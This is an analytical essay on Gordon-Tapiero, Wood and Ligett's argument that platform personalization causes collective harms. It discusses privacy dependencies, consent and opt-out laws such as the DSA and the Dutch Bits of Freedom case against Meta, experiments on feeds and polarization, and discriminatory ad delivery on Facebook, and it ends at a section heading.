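# Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett on the Collective Harms of Platform Personalization

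## The article and its central argument

Online services use data about people to choose much of what each user sees, including which posts come first, which ads appear beside them, and which groups and videos to suggest. This is called personalization. Much of the law on it starts from the individual, giving each person rights over data about her and treating her agreement as permission to use that data. In 2023, Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett argued in *The Case for Establishing a Collective Perspective* that this is the wrong starting point, because platforms learn about one person from what many others disclose, and some of the resulting harms can be seen only by looking across a whole population. They proposed that a trusted third party should be able to do this continuously.

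### Authors and origins

Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero is a legal scholar who held research fellowships in computer science and cyber security at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem when the article came out. Alexandra Wood, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, works on data privacy law. Katrina Ligett is a computer scientist at the Hebrew University whose research covers data privacy and algorithmic fairness. Wood and Ligett had each co-written introductions to differential privacy for non-specialists. This technique adds random noise to a result so that it reveals little about any one person. The article relies on it to address the concern that monitoring platforms would itself invade privacy.

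The article grew out of a project on data cooperatives, which would stand between users and platforms and act for their members. In *Data Co-ops*, a proposal for two workshops, Ligett, Nissim and Gordon-Tapiero complained that platforms leave people open to misuse of their information and deny them fair compensation for what they contribute. The Data Co-Op Lab, whose principal researchers include Wood and Ligett, lists the same two complaints. The 2023 article mentions compensation only in a footnote and includes a data cooperative as just one of several bodies that could monitor platforms.

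*The Case for Establishing a Collective Perspective* (2022), a twelve-page version of the article, appeared first in the proceedings of a symposium on computer science and law held in Washington that November. The 55-page article followed in 2023 in the *Vanderbilt Journal of Entertainment & Technology Law*, and its authors describe the earlier paper as an abridgement. The two have the same thesis, and their abstracts match almost sentence for sentence.

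### The outgoing and incoming vectors

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues define a platform broadly, as an entity that collects, stores, processes, analyses or acts on data about individuals and exists mainly online. The definition covers social networks, search engines and shopping sites, whether they are funded by advertising or subscriptions. They use "users" only for people who use a platform's services. "Individuals" also includes everyone else, even people who never signed up, because platforms hold data about them too.

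In an earlier Hebrew University of Jerusalem blog post, *The Collective Aspect of ‘Incoming Vector’ Personalization*, Gordon-Tapiero followed an invented user named Jane through her day. Jane checks her phone before getting out of bed and finds seventeen updates from one app and eight from another. She sees a notification that a friend has posted a video, watches it, and leaves a supportive comment. Lately she has searched YouTube for healthy quiche recipes, joined a Facebook group called "Healthy Living 2021", and posted pictures of elaborate salads on Instagram.

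All of this is part of the outgoing vector, Ligett's term for the flow of data from users to platforms. The flow also includes much information that Jane would not think of herself as sharing. When she visits a web page with a Facebook "like" button, Facebook learns of the visit whether or not she clicks the button. Her phone may pass on her location, and outside suppliers can add her shopping habits, credit score and voter registration.

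The incoming vector is the content that flows back to Jane, including ads for healthy food, invitations to join similar groups, a reminder of her best friend's birthday, and the order of the posts in her feed. Her reaction to each item goes out as new data and shapes what comes in next. The longer she stays, the more data the platform has and the more closely it can fit content to her, so a company that sells advertising has a strong incentive to keep her engaged. Gordon-Tapiero imagined this process leading Jane from videos about jogging twice a week to training for a marathon. She feared it could also lead someone with a slight interest in a marginal movement to a violent demonstration. Personalization may also keep Jane from seeing a job ad, and she would never know that she missed it.

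The two terms separate things that debates about privacy tend to blur. Privacy rules in practice deal mostly with the outgoing vector, while the harms that concern the authors arrive by the incoming one. (They allow that some principles of data protection, such as the rule that a company may use data only for the purpose for which it collected them, bear on both.)

The article names five such harms: misinformation, manipulation, social polarization, the subversion of autonomy, and discrimination. The evidence for them is uneven. Discrimination has been demonstrated in several experiments, which found that platforms skewed the delivery of job ads by gender. For manipulation, the authors cite Facebook's 2012 experiment on the moods of nearly 700,000 users, who had not given informed consent. Polarization is so far only a suspected harm. The abstract lists it without qualification among the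 things that personalization drives, but in the introduction the authors write that it remains uncertain whether personalization adds to polarization or defuses it. They cite work by the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, who found polarization most marked among people aged 75 and over, the age group that uses the internet least. This uncertainty doesn't weaken their proposal, since they are asking for a way to measure these harms.

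### How data about one person reveal another

Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett call data collective because data about some people let a platform infer things about others. To explain how this happens, they draw on Barocas and Levy's *Privacy Dependencies* (2020), which surveys the ways a person's privacy depends on other people's disclosures and traces them to three sources: her ties to others, her similarities to them and her differences from them.

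Ties are the most intuitive. People who install Facebook's Messenger app give the company permission, sometimes unwittingly, to collect their entire contact list. If enough of Bob's friends do this, Facebook can reconstruct his social circle, even though Bob has given it no information and may want to avoid it altogether. A reviewer of Barocas and Levy's article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship reviews, pointed to consumer genetics as another example. The testing company asks one customer for authorization, and the police then use her profile to look for distant relatives who may have committed crimes.

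A platform can infer a user's traits from similar users, even if they do not know each other. For example, it can look for patterns in the pictures, likes and phrasing of users who state their gender, then use those patterns to classify users who do not. The people it classifies may find this an affront to their dignity, and in some communities the label can put them in danger. Platforms can infer income, sexual orientation and political affiliation in much the same way.

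Other people's disclosures can expose a person by showing how she differs from them. The disclosures establish a norm or a ranking, and she stands out by her distance from the norm or her place in the ranking. For example, an insurer that knows how most of its customers drive can pick out one who drives badly.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues go too far when they conclude that "no single individual can decide to withhold her data from platforms". To infer something about a person from her similarity to others, a platform needs a pattern, which it learns from other people, and some facts about her. Her refusal to share leaves the pattern intact, since one record among millions makes no difference, but it does deprive the platform of facts about her. The article's own example depends on such facts. If a study finds that disagreeable people are more prone to compulsive buying, researchers can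 infer the buying behaviour of people who took no part in the study, so long as they know how those people rank on agreeableness. The blog post retells the story of the retailer Target, which worked out from the purchases of a large group of women that one customer, still at school, was pregnant. To apply the pattern it had found in the other women's purchases, Target needed a record of hers too.

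The inference is also probabilistic. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen (2021) imagines a service that compares a woman named Amy with women known to be pregnant and estimates a 95 per cent chance that she is in her first trimester. Suppose that one woman in fifty on the service is at that stage. The odds for Amy are then 1 to 49 before the service looks at her record, and the record multiplies them by 931, to 19 to 1. If Amy withholds the most telling parts of her record and the rest multiplies the odds only by 10, they become 10 to 49, or a probability of about 17 per cent. That is still higher than the initial 2 per cent, because the service can compare what remains of her record with other women's data. But the drop from 95 to 17 per cent may mean that Amy is not sent coupons.

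How much a person achieves by refusing to share data depends on the kind of dependency. Refusal achieves least against social ties, because Bob's friends supply facts about him as well as the pattern, though he still withholds his clicks, his location and his messages to anyone outside the service. Where almost everybody shares, refusing can itself make a person conspicuous. Later in the article, the authors put the point more carefully: "she alone cannot effectively withhold her data". A defensible version would be that nobody alone controls how much a platform can infer about her, and that the value of withholding her data depends on how much others share.

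### Two claims in one argument

The article makes a second claim, about harms, and often doesn't separate it from the first. The authors write that an outside observer must see what a large number of people receive because data is collective, but the example that follows is about harms. If Jane were the only person using a service, it might be impossible for the service to show her discriminatory or polarizing content, because there would be nobody to compare her with. Even on a platform with many users, a housing ad may reach one White user and miss one Black user by chance, so a single case doesn't prove discrimination. To prove it, an investigator needs the rate at which the ad reached each group, in representative samples large enough for the difference to be statistically significant.

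The article argues that data are collective, because other people's disclosures allow inferences about a person who discloses nothing. It also argues that some harms are collective, because they consist in a difference between people, or a pattern across them, that can be seen only by comparison.

Collective data and collective harm can each occur without the other. In Amy's case, the data are collective but the harm is individual. The service learned about her from other women, but if her employer gets the estimate, the injury is hers, and she can describe it fully without reference to how the service treats anyone else. The reverse would occur on a job site that asks every visitor's sex, infers nothing, and shows engineering vacancies only to those who answer "male". What each visitor sees depends on her own answer alone, but no woman can tell from her own screen that anything is missing,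 because the wrong lies in the contrast with what men see.

The second claim is also too broad. Discrimination is comparative by definition, but detecting it does not always require a survey of users. An inspector with access to the job site's rule could read it. Comparing users becomes necessary when the platform keeps its rule secret, or when a machine-learning system produces the skew without anyone having written a rule. The claim also does not cover all five harms, since a service with only one user could still deceive her or exploit her moods, even though it could not discriminate.

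The two claims support different conclusions. The first is a reason to oppose rules that leave protection to each user's consent, since other people's choices can undo that user's own, but it gives no particular reason to survey a population for unequal treatment. The second does give that reason, and would even if everyone had perfect control over their own data. The authors' criticism of individual control therefore relies mostly on the first claim, and their proposal for monitoring mostly on the second.

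### Viljoen's relational theory

The idea that data are collective draws heavily on Viljoen's work, which the authors cite throughout. She distinguishes two relations in every flow of data: a vertical one between a person and the company that collects their data, and a horizontal one between that person and everyone who shares some relevant feature with them. Contracts and privacy law govern the vertical relation, but the law barely addresses the horizontal one.

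Viljoen's main example starts from a 2018 report that the FBI had given nineteen corporate and academic groups access to images of prisoners' tattoos to develop recognition software. She imagines a company that uses such images to identify gang members. Someone photographs the tattoo of Adam, a prisoner, and the police later detain Ben, who has the same one. A right for Adam to refuse would probably protect Ben as well. In a second version, Adam regrets his time in a gang, so he posts and labels the picture himself on a site for tattoo enthusiasts, hoping it will help identify other members. Nobody has coerced him, and the company uses the picture as he wished. Ben is still detained, but the company has done nothing wrong under a law that covers only the vertical relation.

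Viljoen distinguishes two populations, the people from whom a company collects data and the people on whom it uses the results. Everyone in the second group has an interest in what the first discloses, whichever individuals supply the data. She objects to treating this as a side effect, like pollution. A factory's owner would gladly be rid of its smoke, whereas the power to predict other people's behaviour is much of what makes data worth collecting. In the introduction to *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, she uses the term "social informational harm" for what third parties such as Ben may suffer from the use of somebody else's information. Her deepest objection, however, concerns equality, because data flows can turn membership of a group into a ground for domination. She writes that calling data relational is a description, and that saying people ought to govern data democratically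 is a further, normative claim.

Viljoen uses another invented case to explain what she means by democratic government of data. Waterorg, a public water authority in a drought-prone town, wants readings from every household so that it can share out water fairly as supplies shrink. A resident named Cate objects, but opting out would do her little good, because Waterorg can learn how households like hers use water from others of the same size in the same neighbourhood. The first claim is strongest here, since Cate's refusal might make the authority's information about her less accurate, but it doesn't need that information to set a policy for a whole class of households. If many people opted out, the plan would get worse for everyone, and worst for the poor districts where the risk of shortage is highest. Viljoen therefore holds that Waterorg may make collection compulsory, so long as residents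 have a real say in its purposes and conditions. Watercorp, a private firm that gathers the same readings and sells what it learns to insurers and advertisers, gives residents no such say, and in her view neither consent forms nor payments to households would fix that. The institutions she proposes include public data trusts such as Barcelona's, national statistical agencies with a wider remit, and data collectives run by workers. She only sketches them, and leaves open how such a body should weigh Cate's objection against the needs of the driest district.

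Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues share most of the diagnosis but propose a more modest first step. They want someone outside the platforms to see, in aggregate, how what platforms know about people relates to what those people receive. Any response would then come from regulators, legislators and public pressure. The observer would have no say in what a platform collects or why, so in Viljoen's terms the platform would still be Watercorp. They argue for starting with observation because society cannot sensibly regulate patterns it cannot detect. This is reasonable, although seeing a pattern does not by itself give anyone the power to change it.

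Viljoen also gives a warning that applies to the project from which the article came. She notes that private data trusts generally pool the rights of the people who supply the data, and often ignore the people on whom others will use the results. A cooperative of people like Adam, who supply data, would not represent people like Ben, who are affected by its use. Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett partly address this by insisting on a large, representative population, but a monitor that drew only on a cooperative's own members could still miss people like Ben.

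## Consent and opt-out rules for personalized feeds

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues use their first claim, that other people's disclosures can undo one person's choice, to criticize the many laws and bills that rely on individual choice. The usual tool is notice and consent, in which a platform describes a practice in its terms and the user agrees to them. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues also raise objections that would hold even if nobody's data revealed anything about anyone else. Users often don't read the terms or don't understand what they imply. Even users who understand them can't negotiate, because platforms offer them on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and people who work and socialize online can't realistically leave.

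Under these conditions it is sensible to ignore the terms. The article cites a 2008 estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor that if every user read every privacy policy she agreed to in a year, the lost productivity would come to $781 billion. The loss is hypothetical because users don't do all this reading, although the law assumes they do.

Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett conclude that consent gives users a "pseudo-choice" and relieves platforms of responsibility for the results. They don't rule out a better form of consent, but it would have to offer more than one viable option, explain what each would mean for the user, and take little effort.

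### The GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers much more than consent forms. Its purpose limitation principle ties a company's use of personal data to the purposes the company specified when it collected the data. The regulation also forbids companies from processing data that reveals ethnic origin, health, sexual orientation or similar information, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

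Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett doubt that either rule will do much about personalization. Machine learning looks for patterns that nobody anticipated, so a platform cannot easily say beforehand what it will use the data for. And an innocuous fact can stand in for a protected trait, as a user's location does for race where neighbourhoods are segregated. The GDPR also gives people rights against automated decisions, including the right to have a human intervene and to contest the outcome. The paper cites Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave, who expected these rights to have little practical effect on profiling, except perhaps where advertising discriminates blatantly and with real economic consequences.

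If a platform cannot state its purposes in advance, the purpose limitation rule may be unworkable, or the platform may be breaking the law. The rule also binds the company whether or not the user has read anything, so its failure would not be a failure of individual control. In *An American's Guide to the GDPR* (2021), the legal scholars Meg Leta Jones and Margot Kaminski argue that the regulation does not rest primarily on consent and is as much about risk management and corporate compliance as about individual rights. The 2023 article acknowledges their view in a footnote. If they are right, the case against notice and consent applies to only part of the GDPR. The problem of proxies is harder to answer, since a platform that never records anyone's race can still sort people by it.

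### The DETOUR Act and the emotional contagion study

American bills tend to address one harm at a time. The Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced in 2019 and again in 2021, would make large platforms get informed consent before running psychological or behavioural experiments on their users. The platforms would also have to disclose such experiments periodically to users and the public.

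The best-known experiment of this kind is Facebook's 2012 mood experiment, which Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported in 2014 as a study of emotional contagion. For one week, Facebook withheld some posts containing positive words from one randomly assigned group of users and some containing negative words from another, while comparison groups had posts withheld at random. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words and more positive ones. The largest effects were tiny, around 0.02 standard deviations, and they concern what people wrote, which is only indirect evidence of how they felt. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, apologized for how the company had communicated the study but not for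 running it.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues argue against the bill with an example in which Alice has opted out of experiments but her friend Bob has not. The platform bases its recommendations to Alice partly on what her friends view, so she may still see content that Bob interacted with as a subject in an experiment.

People who opt out can still be affected by experiments on others, but the Facebook study suggests that this effect can be very small. If Alice had been able to opt out in 2012, Facebook would have left her feed alone, and Bob's part in the experiment would have reached her as roughly one fewer cheerful word in every thousand he wrote. Requiring consent would also have respected her claim not to be a research subject without agreeing to it, however small the effect. Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett have a stronger objection when they say that the bill covers only a narrow class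 of tests, while platforms experiment constantly with ranking and design. But they are wrong to say that it relies solely on individual control. Later in the same article they mention that it would set up an independent review board to approve experiments, and they suggest that the board could weigh the consequences for groups.

The sponsors reintroduced the bill in July 2023. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists that version as defunct in its entry *DETOUR Act* (2023).

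### The Filter Bubble Transparency Act

Senator John Thune's Filter Bubble Transparency Act, introduced in 2019 and 2021, addresses the worry that personalized feeds show people mostly what they already believe. It would require large platforms to tell users that an algorithm uses data about them to select content, and to let them switch easily to a version that doesn't use that data, such as a feed with the newest posts first.

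The same objection applies here, though the authors don't use the names Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice switches to the newest-first feed and Bob keeps the ranked one. Bob shares a video that the platform ranked at the top of his feed, and Alice sees it because she follows him, so the ranking still affects what she sees. The alternative feed could leave out everything her contacts post or share, but then she would hardly be on a social network.

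This criticism succeeds against the bill's title but is weaker against what the bill would require. Alice sees the video because Bob chose to pass it on, not because anyone picked it for her based on her profile. He could influence her in much the same way by sending her clippings from a partisan newspaper. A law against that influence would have to interfere with Bob's sharing.

The bill has lasted better than the DETOUR Act, as part of larger legislation. Senator John Thune's *Thune's Big Tech Algorithm Transparency Bill Unanimously Approved by Committee* (2026) announced that the Senate Commerce Committee had approved it within a broader children's safety bill. Filter bubble transparency is now Title II of the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025). According to EDUCAUSE's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act*, senators reintroduced that bill in May 2025, after an earlier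 package had passed the Senate 91 to 3. In March 2026 a House committee approved a competing version along party lines, and Bloomberg Government's *Kids Online Safety Bills Hit Hurdles in Congress* (2026) warned that disagreements between House and Senate Republicans could keep both versions from passing.

### The European opt-out in court

The European Union already has such an opt-out. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), its 2022 law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict a person's traits or behaviour. (Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett cite it as Article 29, its number in the draft.) Under Article 27(3), users must be able to reach the choice directly and easily, and Article 25 prohibits manipulative design. The alternative need not be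 chronological. For example, a list of the day's most popular posts would not use a profile of the user, but it would depend entirely on what other people did.

Facebook and Instagram had a feed without profiling, but it was hard to find, and the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the profiled feed came back whenever the user closed the app. *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*, published by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, says that users who chose the alternative also lost direct access to features such as their messages. In September 2025 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, hoping for a remedy before the parliamentary elections at the end of October.

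The claimant won within weeks. On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice of feed easy to reach and to preserve it when a user moved around the app or closed it. According to Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, the court reasoned that opening another section of an app does not show that a user has changed her mind, and that making her choose again every time leads to "choice fatigue". Meta had argued that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the elections.

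Voters didn't benefit, because on 28 October, the day before the election, the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, although some 4 per cent of users had to wait until mid-March. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026). By then Meta had stopped contesting the breach in that appeal but had announced that it would contest it in separate proceedings. The judges left the penalty at €100,000 a day but doubled the cap to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The court didn't address the features that users lost by opting out, because the group had made no claim about them.

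In August 2026, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's") reported that Meta seemed to be complying with every order. The two sides still disagreed about whether Meta had complied on time, and Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

The case supports much of what Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett say about empty choices, but it also shows that a court can make such choices more meaningful. Checking whether Meta had complied took considerable effort. Meta released the changes in stages and often shows different designs to different groups of users, so when a tester saw the wrong screen, Bits of Freedom couldn't tell whether the cause was a trial, a bug or noncompliance. It needed help from users, technical experts and other organizations. Although each person exercises this right alone, it was hard to verify without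 comparing what many people saw.

The orders cover only Dutch users. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, supervises Meta because the company's European subsidiary is in Dublin. It opened investigations into Facebook and Instagram on the same issue on 5 May 2026 (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). Fines can reach 6 per cent of turnover. The DSA also has tools that don't depend on anyone opting out. In July 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to properly assess the risks of addictive features, including its highly personalized recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

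Fabbri ends by asking whether users will use the control they have gained. Some evidence comes from X, which in 2023 showed its ranked and chronological feeds side by side as tabs. In a sample of nearly 5,000 active American users, 24 per cent said they were using the chronological feed, even though the ranked feed was the default.

### Experiments on feeds and polarization

Several experiments bear on the question about polarization that Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett leave open. The first large one took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in cooperation with Meta. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed for three months and left others with the ranked one. Their samples were about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. In results published in 2023, they reported that users with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms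 and saw more political content. They detected no effect on users' political attitudes or on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching an algorithm off might not undo its earlier effects, so they also tested switching it on. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, they paid users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the ranked one.

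Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved users' opinions to the right, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of views on policy and current events. Of those who switched, 25 per cent thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly affected affective polarization or which party people identified with.

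Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm promotes conservative posts, which leads people to follow conservative activists, and that people keep following them after they leave the ranked feed. People had chosen their original feed, so part of the asymmetry could reflect differences between the two groups. Still, the finding about follows fits the explanation, and it adds to the objection against opt-outs. The algorithm may still influence Alice's chronological feed through accounts she chose to follow while the platform was ranking her feed, as well as through Bob.

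In an experiment published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues altered the ranking itself. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people. Those who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer toward the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by about as much. So feeds can affect partisan feeling, depending on what the ranking promotes, even though the other experiments found no effect.

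These results address a narrower question than the one Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett asked. On three American platforms, giving people a ranked feed or taking it away for a few weeks or months did not detectably raise or lower their affective polarization. Slower effects remain possible, and the University of St.Gallen's summary of the X study suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

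A longer study of the same design would still miss effects that spread from person to person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ranked feed directly adds one point to a person's hostility towards the other party, and that she also absorbs four-fifths of the average hostility of the people she follows. If everyone has a ranked feed, hostility settles at five points, because 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5. A researcher now gives one user a chronological feed. She loses the direct point but still absorbs four from the people she follows, so the researcher measures a drop of one. If the whole population switched, hostility would eventually fall by all five. The experiment can also overstate the effect of a population-wide switch, if contact with others dampens the feed's effect.

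The Alice and Bob example applies here too. People in both arms of the experiment have friends with ranked feeds and read politicians and newspapers that write with the ranking in mind, so those influences cancel out of the comparison. A better test would assign whole communities with few ties between them to one feed or the other. The Dutch ruling changed the interface for an entire country at once, but it only made the alternative easier to choose.

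### What individual control can still do

An opt-out may be worth having even if it doesn't change polarization. *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity* (2025) describes a moral objection to platforms that doesn't depend on evidence about how users change. On this view, the relationship between platform and user is so unequal that it permits manipulation and even a kind of domination. Users gain a little power in that relationship when they can choose a feed that the platform cannot quietly switch back. The Dutch courts reasoned similarly when they tied the choice of feed to the freedom to gather information. The power is limited, though, because Meta designs both feeds and can make one of them annoying to use.

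Some technical projects would give individuals more control. The Solid project lets people keep their data in personal stores, called pods, and decide which applications may read them. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues think this has the same weakness as consent, because a platform can still learn its patterns from people who share their data. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and others have proposed middleware, software that would let each user choose who ranks their feed. The browser extension in the 2025 experiment was a simple version of middleware.

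Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett object that middleware leaves unclear how a user's preferences would interact with the platform's promotion of content, and that it would offer no insight into patterns of personalization. It might also make those patterns harder to see, since anyone looking for discrimination would have to examine many rankers instead of one. But the authors accept that middleware would dilute the platforms' power over political discourse, which would benefit people who never installed it.

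## Housing and job ads on Facebook

Ads for housing and jobs are a good test of the claim that some harms are invisible to any one user. American law already forbids discrimination in these ads on grounds such as race, sex and religion, so nobody has to first show that it is harmful, as they would with polarization. The people affected would also struggle to notice it, as Jane did with the job ad she missed.

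### Targeting by advertisers

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues draw on a 2018 article by Pauline Kim and Sharion Scott, which lists three ways targeted job ads can discriminate. An employer can choose who sees an ad by a protected trait, for example by asking for men aged 18 to 40. It can use a proxy for race, such as ZIP code. Or it can give the platform a list of people, such as its current staff, and ask for a "lookalike audience" that resembles them. If the staff are mostly White men, the audience probably will be too. Recruiting through employees' word of mouth raises a similar problem. In 1990 a federal appeals court found that it had a discriminatory effect, whatever the employer intended, because it served to "freeze the effects of past discrimination".

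Users can't see which traits an advertiser selected, but other advertisers can see which traits Facebook offers. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude users with an African American, Asian American or Hispanic "affinity". Facebook promised changes two weeks later, but a year after that ProPublica found that advertisers could still exclude these users. ProPublica could discover this without surveying users because the option was part of the tool that advertisers use.

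Proxies are harder to detect. A list of ZIP codes doesn't look discriminatory until someone compares it with census data, and an advertiser who combines several criteria may not foresee whom the combination excludes. With a lookalike audience, the platform picks the people, so there may be no list of criteria to inspect.

Facebook restricted these methods in March 2019, when it settled with civil rights groups. Advertisers of housing, jobs and credit would have to use a separate portal, where they could not target by age, gender, cultural affinity or ZIP code, and would have to cover a minimum radius around any location they chose (Insurance Journal, 2019). Facebook replaced lookalike audiences for these ads with a tool called Special Ad Audiences, which Meta dropped three years later (Cormican, 2022, *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*). By then an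 audit had found that the tool was still demographically biased (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*).

### Ad delivery

Kim and Scott's list covers choices that advertisers make. The platform makes a further choice, because an ad rarely reaches everyone in its target audience. Each time a user has a free ad slot, Facebook holds an auction among the ads aimed at her. Imana and colleagues give the formula for an ad's score:

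total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company bids $10 a click for a job ad with a quality score of 0.05, and that Facebook puts the chance of a click at 2 per cent for one man and 1 per cent for one woman. The ad scores 0.25 in his auction and 0.15 in hers. If the best rival ad scores 0.20 in both, Facebook shows the job ad to him but not to her, even though the company targeted both.

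Competition among advertisers can have the same effect even when the predictions are equal. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found that ads for careers in science and technology reached fewer women than men. Women cost more to reach because advertisers value them more as an audience, so an algorithm that optimizes for cost-effectiveness will show the ads to more men than women.

In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues tested how Facebook delivers ads by buying some themselves. They ran different ads with the same target audience and budget, so that any difference in who saw them would come from the platform. Facebook tells advertisers the gender and region of the people an ad reached, but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's voter records to build audiences of Black people from some regions and White people from others, so they could infer race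 from region. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 72 per cent White and 90 per cent male. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85 per cent female, and the audience for taxi company ads was 75 per cent Black.

In 2021, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann found a gender skew on Facebook when they compared ads for jobs with similar requirements, such as delivering pizza and delivering groceries. They chose similar jobs because a platform might otherwise reply that more men than women want to cut timber, or are qualified to.

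For ad delivery, the claim about invisibility holds up well. Neither the users nor an employer who asked for a mixed audience would have seen anything wrong in the settings. But the researchers could observe the population without recruiting a panel of users, because Facebook gives every advertiser some totals. Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett point out that such experiments find only the harm they are designed to measure, at one moment. The experiments also cover only the ads that researchers place, so they can't show how Facebook delivered a real employer's job ads.

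### Law without evidence

The Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with discrimination in housing ads in 2019, soon after the settlement with the civil rights groups. That year the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also found that seven employers had broken federal law by excluding women or older workers from the audiences of their job ads. (One footnote in the article presents this as a finding about how Facebook showed ads. Another correctly says that it was against the employers.)

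Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues think there is a strong argument that civil rights law already prohibits targeting by a protected trait. But platforms rarely disclose what they know about users or what they show them, so regulators and watchdogs lack the evidence to investigate, especially where an advertiser used a proxy or a lookalike audience. The employers' cases fit this account because they concerned explicit exclusions that an ad's settings would reveal. Private plaintiffs had less success. In 2020 a federal court dismissed a class action that accused T-Mobile and Amazon of hiding job ads from people over forty, though it let the plaintiffs seek more evidence and file again.

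The housing department's case shows that an agency with investigative powers can get further. It led to a federal complaint that covered Facebook's own algorithms as well as the advertisers' choices. But the complaint wasn't filed until June 2022, almost six years after ProPublica's first report.

### What ad disclosure leaves out

Lawmakers have mostly tried to fill the gap by making platforms publish information about ads. The Honest Ads Act, which Senators Mark Warner, Amy Klobuchar and Lindsey Graham proposed after Russia interfered in the 2016 election, would make platforms disclose who paid for a political ad and keep a public database of such ads. Each entry would describe the audience the advertiser targeted. The bill would not cover ordinary housing or job ads, and a description of the targeted audience does not show who the platform delivered the ad to. In Ali and colleagues' experiment,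 the ads for the lumber and cashier jobs would have had the same audience description.

The DSA covers commercial ads too. Article 39 (Article 30 in the draft that Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues discuss) requires the largest platforms to keep a repository with a copy of each ad, its targeting criteria and the number of people it reached, but not those people's personal attributes. Suppose a warehouse in Lyon advertises to all local adults, and the platform shows the ad to 9,000 men and 1,000 women. The entry could list "adults in Lyon" and "10,000 people", which would not reveal the imbalance. Some platforms don't meet even this requirement. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, including a repository that contained incorrect information and hampered research into the risks of advertising, according to Bellissens (2026), in *European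 Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

Representative Lori Trahan's Social Media DATA Act of 2021 would come closer by giving academic researchers and the Federal Trade Commission access to all ads, along with their targeting criteria and the demographics of the people who saw them. An investigator could then see the nine-to-one split in Lyon. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues object that the bill focuses on ads. This matters less for job discrimination than for other harms, but some housing discrimination happens outside ads. Joshua Asplund and colleagues found that housing sites treated users differently by race and gender in both the properties they recommended and the ads they showed.

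The omission is serious for disinformation, because even a complete archive of ads with full demographics would have missed much of the Russian material from the 2016 election. Robert Mueller's report found that much of this material was not advertising. Twitter acknowledged that about 1.4 million of its users had been exposed to content from nearly 4,000 accounts controlled by Russia's Internet Research Agency, and unsuspecting users spread it further. On Facebook, the agency used fake profiles to promote rallies and invite reporters to them.

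A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Doris Matsui would instead require platforms to assess whether their algorithms produced disparate outcomes in ads for housing, jobs, education, insurance or credit. Platforms would keep records that the Federal Trade Commission could demand, but they would still measure their own discrimination.

Even the demographics of an ad's audience are weak evidence of bias without a baseline. If nine in ten adults who use the service in Lyon are men, an unbiased system would show an ad there to nine men for every woman.

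### The Variance Reduction System

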